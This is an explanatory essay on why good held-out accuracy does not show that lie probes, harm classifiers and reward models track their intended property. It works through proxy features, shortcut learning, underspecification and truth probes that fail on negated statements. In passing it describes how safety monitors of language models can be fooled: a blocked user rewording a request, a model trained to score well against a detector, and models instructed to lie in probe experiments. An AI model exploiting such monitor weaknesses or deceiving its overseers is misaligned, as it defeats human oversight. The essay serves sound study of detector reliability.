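# Why good held-out accuracy does not show that a detector tracks the intended property

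## What a held-out test measures and what it means to track a property

In machine learning, a detector is a model that scores an input for some property. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, use detectors to flag lies in a model's replies, block harmful requests and judge which of two answers is better. The usual evidence that a detector works is its accuracy on a held-out test. The developer collects labelled examples, sets some aside, trains the detector on the rest, and counts how often its predictions match the labels on the held-out examples.

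Good held-out accuracy shows that the detector has learned something that carries over to new examples of the same kind. It may have learned the *intended property*, the one the developer had in mind, or a *proxy feature*, which correlates with the label in the collected examples but is not the intended property.

### Three kinds of detector

A *probe* is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies. A user asks a language model whether a statement such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is true, and a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe receives the question, the reply and the activations from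 the reply, but not the system prompt, and classifies the reply as honest or a lie. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

The simplest probes are linear. Following the general form in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, such a probe multiplies the activations h by learned weights w, adds a learned constant b, and converts the result into a probability:

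P(lie) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Designers also choose which activations to read. One probe in *Did you lie?* (2026) reads them at the point where the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether its last message was a lie.

A harm classifier usually works on text alone. The classifier in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) receives a user's request and a written safety policy, then returns "safe", "unsafe" or, when the request's intent or context is ambiguous, "controversial". It should return "unsafe" when a user asks for step-by-step help with picking a neighbour's lock. A company can place such a classifier in front of its chatbot and block whatever it flags. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), monitors of this sort are now standard for the most advanced models.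 Harm detectors can also use a language model's activations, so they overlap with probes. The detector in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) takes 4,096 numbers from a model's last layer and classifies the prompt as harmful or benign.

A *reward model* takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns a single number. Given "Why is the sky blue?", it should assign a higher number to an answer about the scattering of sunlight than to one about reflections from the sea. Developers use these numbers to pick the best of several answers, or as a training signal for another model that writes answers. They train the reward model on comparisons in which a person marks the better of two answers to the same prompt.

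Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard training method from the Bradley–Terry model of preference. That model assumes that every answer has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of A winning against B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its score r, the formula becomes

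P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. From the difference of 1.5, the model predicts that people will prefer A with probability 0.82. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to people's actual choice. This penalty is 0.20 if they chose A and 1.70 if they chose B, so a surprising choice shifts the scores much more.

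The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it at 0.82, and a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends evaluating reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs, their calibration (whether answers with a predicted 80% chance of winning win about 80% of the time) and the behaviour they lead to in use.

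### Splits and scores

How a developer divides the examples affects what the test can show. Goyal and colleagues had around 450 statements for each language model, with 6 to 12 recorded exchanges about each statement. They assigned 70% of the statements to training and 30% to testing, so no statement appeared in both. If they had divided the exchanges instead, a probe could have memorised in training that "false" is the wrong reply to the Tripoli statement, then scored well on other exchanges about Tripoli without learning anything about lying.

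Many developers also keep a third part, the validation set, for decisions such as when to stop training or where to set the threshold for flagging. *Safety Beyond the Interface* uses 80% of its prompts for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, with the same proportion of harmful prompts in each part.

With few examples, the accuracy on a single split can be high or low by chance. *Cross-validation* reduces this effect by rotating the test set. A developer with 100 examples might divide them into five groups of 20 and train five detectors, each on four of the groups, then test each detector on the group left out. If they get 18, 17, 19, 16 and 18 examples right, the cross-validated accuracy is 88 out of 100. But all five groups come from the same collection. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes a more demanding rotation by the computer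 scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. They had six sets of true and false statements, each on a different subject, such as animals, cities or chemical elements, and they trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth.

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the label, and it is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A classifier that flags 40 of the harmful requests and 95 of the 950 harmless ones gets 40 + 855 = 895 requests right, an accuracy of 89.5%. A classifier that never flags anything gets 950 right, an accuracy of 95%.

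*Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by computing accuracy separately for each label and averaging the two. The first classifier is right on 80% of the harmful requests and 90% of the harmless ones, so its balanced accuracy is 85%. The one that never flags anything gets 0% and 100%, which averages to 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Both of these figures depend on the threshold at which a score becomes a flag, but *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores three lies at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest replies at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. Below 0.5, positives tend to score lower than negatives,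 and a detector with an AUROC of 0 separates the two groups perfectly but with the labels swapped.

A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the threshold someone needs. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by language models that act through software tools, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set so that it falsely flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set for 1%.

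For reward models, the equivalent measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the answer people preferred higher than the other answer. If it does so for 170 of 200 pairs, its pairwise accuracy is 85%. Pairwise accuracy resembles AUROC, except that it compares only answers to the same prompt.

All these measures are averages over examples from one collection, and they describe how well a detector's output matches the labels there. An accuracy of 90% on 1,000 independently drawn examples has a standard error of just under one percentage point, so the accuracy for the population they were drawn from very probably lies between 88% and 92%. The calculation gives no bounds for any other population. The labels also limit these measures. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, a probe most directly learns to predict the label, which matches the truth only where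 the labelling is correct.

### Tracking and correlating

A detector *tracks* a property over a stated range of inputs if its verdict changes when the property changes and stays the same when only other features change. Write z(x) for the property of an input x, and d(x) for the detector's verdict on it. Then d tracks z over a range R if, for every two inputs x and x′ in R,

d(x) = d(x′) exactly when z(x) = z(x′)

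For a reward model, the input is a pair of answers, the verdict is which answer the model scores higher, and the property is which answer is better.

Suppose a chatbot receives three requests. The first is "Which garden plants would poison a dog? I want to keep mine safe." The second is "Which garden plants would poison a dog? I want to be rid of the neighbour's." The third is "What could I leave by the fence so that the dog next door never barks again?" The first two share a topic and most of their words, but only the second is harmful. The third has the same harmful purpose as the second but is worded differently. A classifier that tracks harmfulness flags only the second and third requests, while one that responds to the word "poison" flags only the first and second.

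The word could still *correlate* with the label, meaning that the two occur together more often than they would by chance. If 90 of 100 harmful requests in a collection contain "poison", and 10 of 100 harmless ones do, a detector that checks only for that word is 90% accurate on that collection.

A detector that gives yes-or-no verdicts and tracks a property over R, without reversing its verdicts, is correct on every input in R. Tracking differs from held-out accuracy in which inputs count and how much. A held-out test weights each kind of input by how often it appears in the collection, and gives no weight to kinds that never appear. A claim of tracking covers every combination of features in the stated range, including a harmful request that avoids all the usual words. Real detectors fall short of the definition to some degree, so researchers estimate how often the verdict changes when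 it should stay the same, and how often it stays the same when it should change.

A claim that a detector tracks a property has to state the range of inputs it covers, because hardly any detector tracks its property over all possible inputs. A harm classifier may track harm in plain English requests and fail on the same requests in Welsh or in code. Correlation is easier to achieve than tracking. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, remarks that almost everything correlates with almost everything else in some way. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it.

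### What a probe's accuracy shows about the model it reads

People who build lie probes often want to go further and claim something about the language model itself, for example that its activations mark a statement as false while its reply asserts the statement. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property. Levinstein and Herrmann, who had found that probes for truth often failed on simple negated sentences, restate them for the case of truth:

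- **Information.** The pattern must carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The model must use the pattern to accomplish its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

"Information" here has its technical meaning. In Yetman's example, smoke carries information about fire because knowing whether there is smoke reduces uncertainty about whether there is fire.

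Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the use condition with an uncle who gives stock tips and is always wrong. A nephew who reverses every tip will forecast prices well using only what the uncle tells him, but his forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own bad predictions. A probe is like the nephew because its training rewards it for turning activations into correct labels by any method that works.

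It matters that representations can be wrong, because they should help explain errors. Harding imagines a language model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation only makes sense if activations can misrepresent a word.

Harding shows why a probe's success on unseen examples is direct evidence for the information condition. Let Z be the property and h the activations. The information that h carries about Z equals H(Z) − H(Z|h), the uncertainty about Z beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected loss (a measure of error that also penalises misplaced confidence) cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so the information is at least H(Z) minus the loss. If lies and honest replies are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and an expected loss of 0.3 bits means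 that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about lying. A probe's failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, the probe may be too simple to extract it.

A probe's accuracy does not show whether the language model uses the information the probe finds, because the model's own task plays no part in calculating that accuracy. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that researchers train the model first and then train the probe on activations from the finished model. The probe's accuracy would be the same whether the model's later layers relied on the information or ignored it. Belinkov also describes a test by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could sometimes still recover the property from the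 activations.

Evidence that the model uses the information therefore has to come from an intervention. Harding proposes reducing the information that the activations carry about the property, leaving them otherwise unchanged, and seeing whether the model gets worse at its task. Leaving them otherwise unchanged is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties at once.

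Accuracy does not show whether the misrepresentation condition is met either. A probe's error on a sentence lowers the score by the same amount whether the activations represent the sentence incorrectly or the probe misclassifies activations that represent it correctly.

Philosophers disagree about whether this last condition belongs on the list. Yetman drops it, arguing that accuracy and inaccuracy alone do not explain success and failure. For example, a map that is right about the motorways and wrong about everything else still works for a driver who stays on the motorways. The use condition has had more support. Yetman keeps a similar condition and, according to Yetman, so do Herrmann and Levinstein (2024). Their paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, sets out requirements for a representation to count as a belief.

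A lie detector can work without meeting the use condition. If lying leaves a trace in the activations that the model never uses, a probe that reads the trace can still track lying on any inputs where the trace appears. The information condition does not guarantee that the trace will appear on inputs unlike those in the test. Harding defines the information relative to the inputs of a particular task, so a successful probe shows only that the condition holds for inputs like the ones tested.

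## Why a held-out test cannot tell two features apart

A held-out score comes with a statistical guarantee, and the guarantee is the same for a detector that responds to the intended property as for one that responds to a proxy feature. It rests on an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Suppose a developer tests a finished detector on n labelled examples, each an independent random draw from one population. Write a for the detector's accuracy over the whole population and â for its accuracy on the n examples. Then, for any margin t,

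P(|â − a| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t:

t = √(ln 40 / 2n)

With 2,000 examples, t is 0.030, so the measured accuracy is very probably within three percentage points of the true one. With 200,000 examples the margin shrinks to 0.3 points.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the margin of error by holding the classifier fixed, scoring each example 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the average score. The proof uses nothing else about the classifier, so a probe that detects deception and a rule that counts commas get the same margin of error if they are tested on the same number of examples.

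Hoeffding's margin has to hold for every possible accuracy, and *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that this makes it very loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. For a detector with 98% accuracy on 2,000 examples, the ordinary standard error gives a margin of about 0.6 points. This tighter calculation also uses only the ones and zeros, so it cannot show which feature produced them either.

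### Two detectors and one test

Suppose a company builds a harm classifier for its chatbot. It pays contractors to write harmful requests and takes an equal number of harmless ones from its chat logs. The contractors write in complete sentences, and 98% of their requests end with a full stop, compared with only 2% of the requests from the logs. The rule "a request that ends with a full stop is harmful" therefore agrees with the label on 98% of all the requests.

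The company has two candidate detectors. The *purpose detector* responds to what the request is for and is right 96% of the time, whatever the punctuation. The *full-stop detector* flags all requests that end with a full stop and no others.

In a held-out test of 2,000 requests, 1,960 are either harmful with a full stop or harmless without one. The other 40 are 20 harmful requests without a full stop and 20 harmless requests with one, and only these can show whether a detector responds to harmfulness or to the full stop. The purpose detector gets about 38 of the 40 right, and the full-stop detector gets none. But the purpose detector also makes about 78 mistakes on the other 1,960, where the full-stop detector makes none, so the purpose detector scores 96% overall and the full-stop detector scores 98%.

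A developer who keeps the detector with the higher score will therefore keep the full-stop detector. If the purpose detector's errors are unrelated to punctuation, the purpose detector will score higher in only about one in 10,000 tests of this size. Combining the two detectors does not help either. They disagree on about 117 of the 2,000 requests, and the full-stop detector is right on 78 of those, so a system trained to combine their outputs as accurately as possible will learn to follow the full-stop detector whenever they disagree.

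More data from the same source makes the company more confident in its choice. With 2,000 examples, Hoeffding's margins around the two scores overlap. With 200,000, they put the full-stop detector's accuracy between 97.7% and 98.3% and the purpose detector's between 95.7% and 96.3%. The company can then correctly conclude, with near certainty, that the full-stop detector is more accurate on this collection.

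A much smaller test of a different kind can tell the two detectors apart. Suppose we take 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests and edit the endings so that half of each group has a full stop. The full stop then carries no information about the label, so the full-stop detector gets about 50% right, while the purpose detector gets about 96%. With only 100 examples, Hoeffding's margin is almost 14 points, but the scores differ by 46 points.

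### How a rare group's failure disappears

Sort the requests into four groups by label (harmful or harmless) and by proxy (full stop or none). Overall accuracy is the sum, over the groups, of each group's share of the collection multiplied by the detector's accuracy in that group:

accuracy = Σ share(label, proxy) × accuracy(label, proxy)

| Group | Share of collection | Purpose detector | Full-stop detector |
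|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, full stop | 49% | 96% | 100% |
| Harmless, no full stop | 49% | 96% | 100% |
| Harmful, no full stop | 1% | 96% | 0% |
| Harmless, full stop | 1% | 96% | 0% |
| All requests | 100% | 96% | 98% |

A group that makes up 1% of the collection can lower overall accuracy by at most one point, even if the detector gets every example in it wrong. Balanced accuracy does not reveal the failure either, because it averages over the two labels, and each label contains one large group and one small one. The full-stop detector's balanced accuracy is also 98%.

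Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured this effect on three real tasks. For the first, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds, mostly waterbirds onto water and landbirds onto land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. A standard image classifier reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images but 60.0% on its worst group. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and the proxy was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On a language task in which words like "never" tend to accompany one of the labels, accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

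The same classifiers were right on at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, so checking training accuracy by group would have shown no problem. They had fitted the rare cases without learning anything that carried over to new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues also trained classifiers to do as well as possible on the worst group. This training, combined with a strong penalty against overfitting, raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour from 41.1% to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%. Someone choosing between the two classifiers by average accuracy would pick the one that misclassifies more than half of its worst group, just as the company picks the full-stop detector.

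Reporting accuracy by group is an obvious remedy, but it has two limits. First, the rare groups are small. With 20 examples, Hoeffding's margin is 30 points, so the test can reveal a detector that gets all 20 wrong but cannot distinguish 80% accuracy from 95%. Second, someone has to think of the proxy before they can sort by it, and sorting by one feature leaves others mixed together within each group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the rare group in the waterbird images. One method had scored slightly better than its rivals on the original images, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the change.

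### When the proxy reverses

The shares of the four groups depend on where the requests come from, and a new source can change them so much that ending with a full stop becomes more common among harmless requests than harmful ones. Let p be the proportion of harmful requests that end with a full stop, and q the proportion of harmless ones that do. The full-stop detector scores a request 1 if it ends with a full stop and 0 otherwise.

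AUROC compares a random harmful request with a random harmless one and counts a tie as half. The harmful request wins if it has a full stop and the harmless one does not, which has probability p(1 − q). They tie if both have one or neither does, which has probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). So

AUROC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2

In the company's collection, 98% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones end with a full stop, so a classifier that detects only the full stop has an AUROC of 0.98. Where punctuation is unrelated to harm, the two percentages are equal and the AUROC is 0.5. The company might sell the classifier to a law firm, where staff punctuate carefully and the few people attempting misuse type in haste. If 90% of harmless requests and 10% of harmful ones there end with a full stop, the AUROC is 0.1.

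On a large enough test, an AUROC well below 0.5 means that the detector's output still varies with the label, but in the wrong direction. Some lie probes have produced such scores on data from new sources. One explanation is that a proxy's relationship to the label has reversed, although a mistake in coding the labels would produce the same result. Flipping the detector's verdicts would raise the score at the law firm but lower it on the original collection, because the direction of the relationship depends on the source of the data.

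### Where proxies come from

In the example, the proxy arose because harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. Anything that distinguishes the two sources also distinguishes the labels. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) describes a collection of Urdu news built this way. Its compilers took real articles from newspaper and news channel websites, and fake ones from fact-checking portals and social media. Expert journalists verified every article, so the labels were probably sound. But the fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35.

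Haroon trained a multilingual language model on 80% of this collection. On the remaining 20%, its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.929. Haroon then tested a model trained on the whole collection on 13,388 articles from a second collection, half of them fake, in which real and fake articles both averaged 160 to 170 words. The model labeled 99.7% of them fake, as expected from a rule that treats long articles as fake. A model trained on the second collection reached an F1 of 0.771 on the first, compared with 0.954 on held-out articles from the second. The asymmetry between the two directions supports length as the main cause, but other causes remain possible because the second collection also contains much more cricket and entertainment news.

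Templates create proxies even when all the examples have one author. If the company had produced its harmful requests by filling in "Explain how to ___ without getting caught", the words "without getting caught" would mark harmful requests in both the training set and the test set. A detector that learned only the template would score almost perfectly on the test set, but that score would be little evidence that it could detect harmful requests in any other form.

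Near-duplicates can also link an irrelevant feature to the label, and this is harder to notice. Suppose the contractors write 100 harmful requests and reword each one ten times. If one of the originals mentions a brand of paint, that brand now appears in ten harmful requests and perhaps in no harmless ones. If those ten are divided between the training and test sets, a detector that memorises the brand name gains accuracy on the test too. The developer can prevent this by keeping all ten in the same set, as Goyal and colleagues did with their statements.

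Near-duplicates also weaken the guarantee, because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, notes that without independence, a sample's average may never converge to the true value, however large the sample. If 2,000 test requests are rewordings of 200 originals, and a detector gets all versions of each original right or all of them wrong, the test is only as informative as 200 independent examples, and the margin is almost 10 points instead of 3.

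*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) shows that splitting a sample into more parts for cross-validation does not necessarily add evidence, because detectors trained in different rounds share most of their training data and tend to make the same errors. Every part of the company's collection also has the same pattern of full stops.

### Artefacts, shortcuts and underspecification

Researchers met this problem in several fields before anyone built lie probes for chatbots. One influential case came from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for this task, researchers showed paid workers a sentence, often a photo caption, and asked them to write three more: one definitely true given the first, one that might be true, and one definitely false.

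Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences alone, without the captions. It chose the right label for 67% of the test examples, whereas always guessing the most common label would have scored 34%. The task is to judge how two sentences relate, so a classifier that sees only one cannot be doing it. It was picking up the workers' habits, which Gururangan et al. call *annotation artefacts*. To contradict a caption, many workers added "nobody" or "never". To write something that followed from it, they replaced specific words with general ones. The instructions may have encouraged this, since the example they gave turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became telltale words for that label.

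Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into examples the one-sentence classifier had labelled correctly and examples it had not. The best of three stronger models, which used both sentences, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. That is likely, though the second group may also contain sentences that are harder to judge by their meaning. They also warned against simply deleting the easy examples, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign that a sentence is *not* a contradiction.

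*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that examples written by language models contain artefacts similar to those in examples written by crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that the models produce some of the same artefacts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still measured the artefacts in SNLI, and tried to reduce them, eight years after their discovery.

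*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that failures like this, from many areas of machine learning, have one underlying cause. It defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on held-out data from the same source but fails on data that differ systematically from it. In one example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify these pictures by at least three rules, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Held-out pictures with the same layout cannot distinguish the three rules. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

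They also argue that larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts, because the biases that create them are systematic. One of their examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token in the scans, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others.

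Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) later tested which available features a network uses. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, they built artificial data with two features and separately varied how well each predicted the label and how easy it was to extract from the input. In some runs, the intended feature was right 90% of the time, while the shortcut was right 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. Networks with even one nonlinear layer relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and if the shortcut was easy enough to extract, they could rely on it more than on the intended feature. So a detector may use a proxy even when the intended property would give a higher held-out score. Linear models showed little of this bias, which is mildly reassuring about linear probes. But a linear model will still use a proxy to the extent that the proxy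 predicts the label, and in the company's collection the proxy predicts the label better than anything else does.

Language models that write out their reasoning also take shortcuts. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the experimenters planted a signal in the written steps, and this signal matched the answer throughout training. When they broke the link, the models' answers often followed the signal. In two cases the paper examines closely, a second kind of model, designed so that it could not see the signal, remained accurate.

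*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) separates two situations that earlier work had often treated as one. In a *structural* failure, the best held-out score requires the proxy, as in the company's case, where the full-stop detector scores two points higher than the purpose detector. In *underspecification*, the same training procedure can produce many detectors that have equally good held-out scores but behave differently elsewhere. If the purpose detector also scored 98%, something arbitrary would decide which of the two the company got.

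D'Amour and colleagues showed that this happens in practice by training 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary held-out images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's rank on the ordinary images was almost useless for predicting its rank on the pixelated ones. The researchers found the same pattern in classifiers of retinal photographs when they tested them on images from an unfamiliar type of camera.

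Models with nearly the same held-out accuracy can differ widely on other data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT on natural language inference 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out data. They were then tested on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would give 50%. In the training data, a sentence made up of words from the first sentence usually follows from it. The versions near 0% behaved as if it always does, which gives the wrong answer on every one of these pairs.

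More recent papers extend the finding beyond classifiers and address how to choose between candidates. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes five decision-making policies that behaved identically when they had five jobs to complete but differently when they had more. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports results for sets of 50 medical-imaging models. Among models with no statistically detectable difference in accuracy, the validation score predicted the test score poorly. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) identifies the smallest test that can distinguish two candidates when the collected data cannot. The 100 requests with edited endings are an informal version of such a test.

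### When a proxy is harmless

The company might reply that it does not care why the classifier works. If 98% of the classifier's verdicts in the test are correct, and the requests it receives in use are like the test requests, 98% of its verdicts in use will also be correct.

This is a good argument, and Hoeffding's inequality supports it, because the inequality applies to any further examples from the same population, whichever feature the detector uses. Useful predictions often rest on features that are not causes. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Brighter nights do not raise the tide, but a model that predicted tides from them might do fairly well. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) notes that people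 use context too, and counts a proxy as harmful only when it can trigger the verdict on its own, as when a bird feeder alone leads an image classifier to output "hummingbird".

For the company's argument to succeed, four conditions have to hold.

1. **The mix of cases stays the same.** The four groups must occur in use in about the same proportions as in the test, and the detector must be about as accurate within each. The full-stop detector's accuracy is simply the rate at which full stops agree with harm. If that falls to 80%, so does the accuracy.
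2. **Only the average matters.** The full-stop detector blocks every harmless request that ends with a full stop. A customer who always punctuates can never use the chatbot, while a detector with the same accuracy and scattered errors would inconvenience everyone slightly.
3. **Nobody chooses inputs in response to the verdicts.** A user whose request is blocked may try again without the full stop. Training another model to earn a good score from the detector creates the same pressure, with many more attempts.
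4. **The company claims no more than the test supports.** "Agrees with our labels on 98% of requests like these" is justified. "Recognises harmful requests" is not.

The first condition allows a little leeway. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that a model close to the best available on one population remains close to the best on a slightly different one, provided the right label for each input does not change. But if the agreement between full stops and harm fell from 98% to 97%, the theorem would guarantee only that the detector stayed within about 12 points of the best. The actual loss would be one point, but we know this only because the example states exactly what the detector responds to.

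Whether the first condition is plausible depends on how the proxy arose. Cows stand on grass in the world as well as in photograph collections, so a classifier that uses grass to recognise cows may do well for years. But a proxy that comes from how someone assembled the data will usually stop working as soon as the detector is deployed. The full stop predicted harm only because contractors wrote one half of the collection and users wrote the other. In deployment, all the requests come from users, so there is no reason to expect harmful requests to end in a full stop more often than harmless ones.

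Before relying on the detector, a developer can check for a mismatch by training a second classifier to tell examples in one set from examples in another, as Geirhos and colleagues suggest. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the two sets differ. If it fails, that is some evidence that they match, but the evidence is weakest for rare cases. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, even a complete change in how people word the harmful ones barely changes the overall stream of requests.

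## Lie detectors that had learned something else

The full-stop detector was an invented example, but researchers have found the same fault in real lie detectors. They usually found it by running a second test in which a suspected proxy was no longer correlated with the label.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell built an early lie detector on the idea that a language model's activations might show whether a statement is true even when the model writes something false. They fed a model 6,084 statements, about half of them true, and trained a small neural network to predict from the activations at the end of each statement whether it was true. They tested the network on each subject in turn after training it on the others, so it could not succeed merely by learning facts about cities or animals.

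Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for Meta's language model LLaMA 30b and added a seventh set of statements, about capital cities. For each subject and each of three late layers, they trained ten probes on the other subjects and kept the most accurate one. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 on chemical elements to 0.97 on capitals, which overlapped heavily with the cities in the training data. On science facts it was about 0.82.

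They then negated the statements. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and its label changed from true to false. The original sets contained few sentences of this form. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The probes scored 0.37 to 0.41 on negated science facts and 0.43 to 0.56 on negated statements about companies.

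A probe that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same label, so it would be right about the negation only when it was wrong about the original. If it scored 0.82 on the originals, it would score about 0.18 on the negations. A probe that responded to "true and contains no negation" would label every negated statement false and score about 0.5. The accuracy on science facts lies between these two scores, so the probes probably followed neither rule exactly.

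Levinstein and Herrmann tried to improve the probes by adding training data. They added the original science facts and 550 negated statements about companies, so the training set included the affirmative version of every test statement, as well as negations on another subject. Accuracy on the negated science facts rose only to between 0.53 and 0.60. When they swapped the two subjects, accuracy on negated company statements was between 0.57 and 0.63.

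Azaria and Mitchell's rotation across subjects could not have revealed the problem, because the statements had much the same form in every subject. Negation is also only one of many possible proxies in such data. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, a probe would have scored well on the original sets if it had responded to whether a statement was

- true and free of negation
- true and written in the style of Wikipedia
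- true and verifiable, or easy to verify online
- true and socially acceptable to assert
- true and commonly believed
- true or asserted in textbooks
- true or believed by most Westerners
- true or ambiguous
- accepted by the scientific community
- believed by some particular person

Better data can rule out some of these. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt it can rule out all of them, because developers need statements they can label with confidence, and those tend to be ones that people can verify and mostly agree on.

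### Training without labels

One response is to avoid labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement and its negation. The method relies on logic, since exactly one member of each pair is true. Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the affirmative statement and p⁻ for its output on the negated one, both between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

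(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises a probe whose two outputs do not add up to 1. The second penalises outputs close to 0.5. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has no loss from the first term, but the second gives it a loss of 0.25.

A probe has a loss of zero if it outputs 1 for every true statement and 0 for every false one, but also if it outputs 1 for every affirmative statement and 0 for every negated one, whether or not they are true. Burns and colleagues foresaw this and tried to remove information about grammatical form from the activations by normalising them separately for affirmative and negated statements, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

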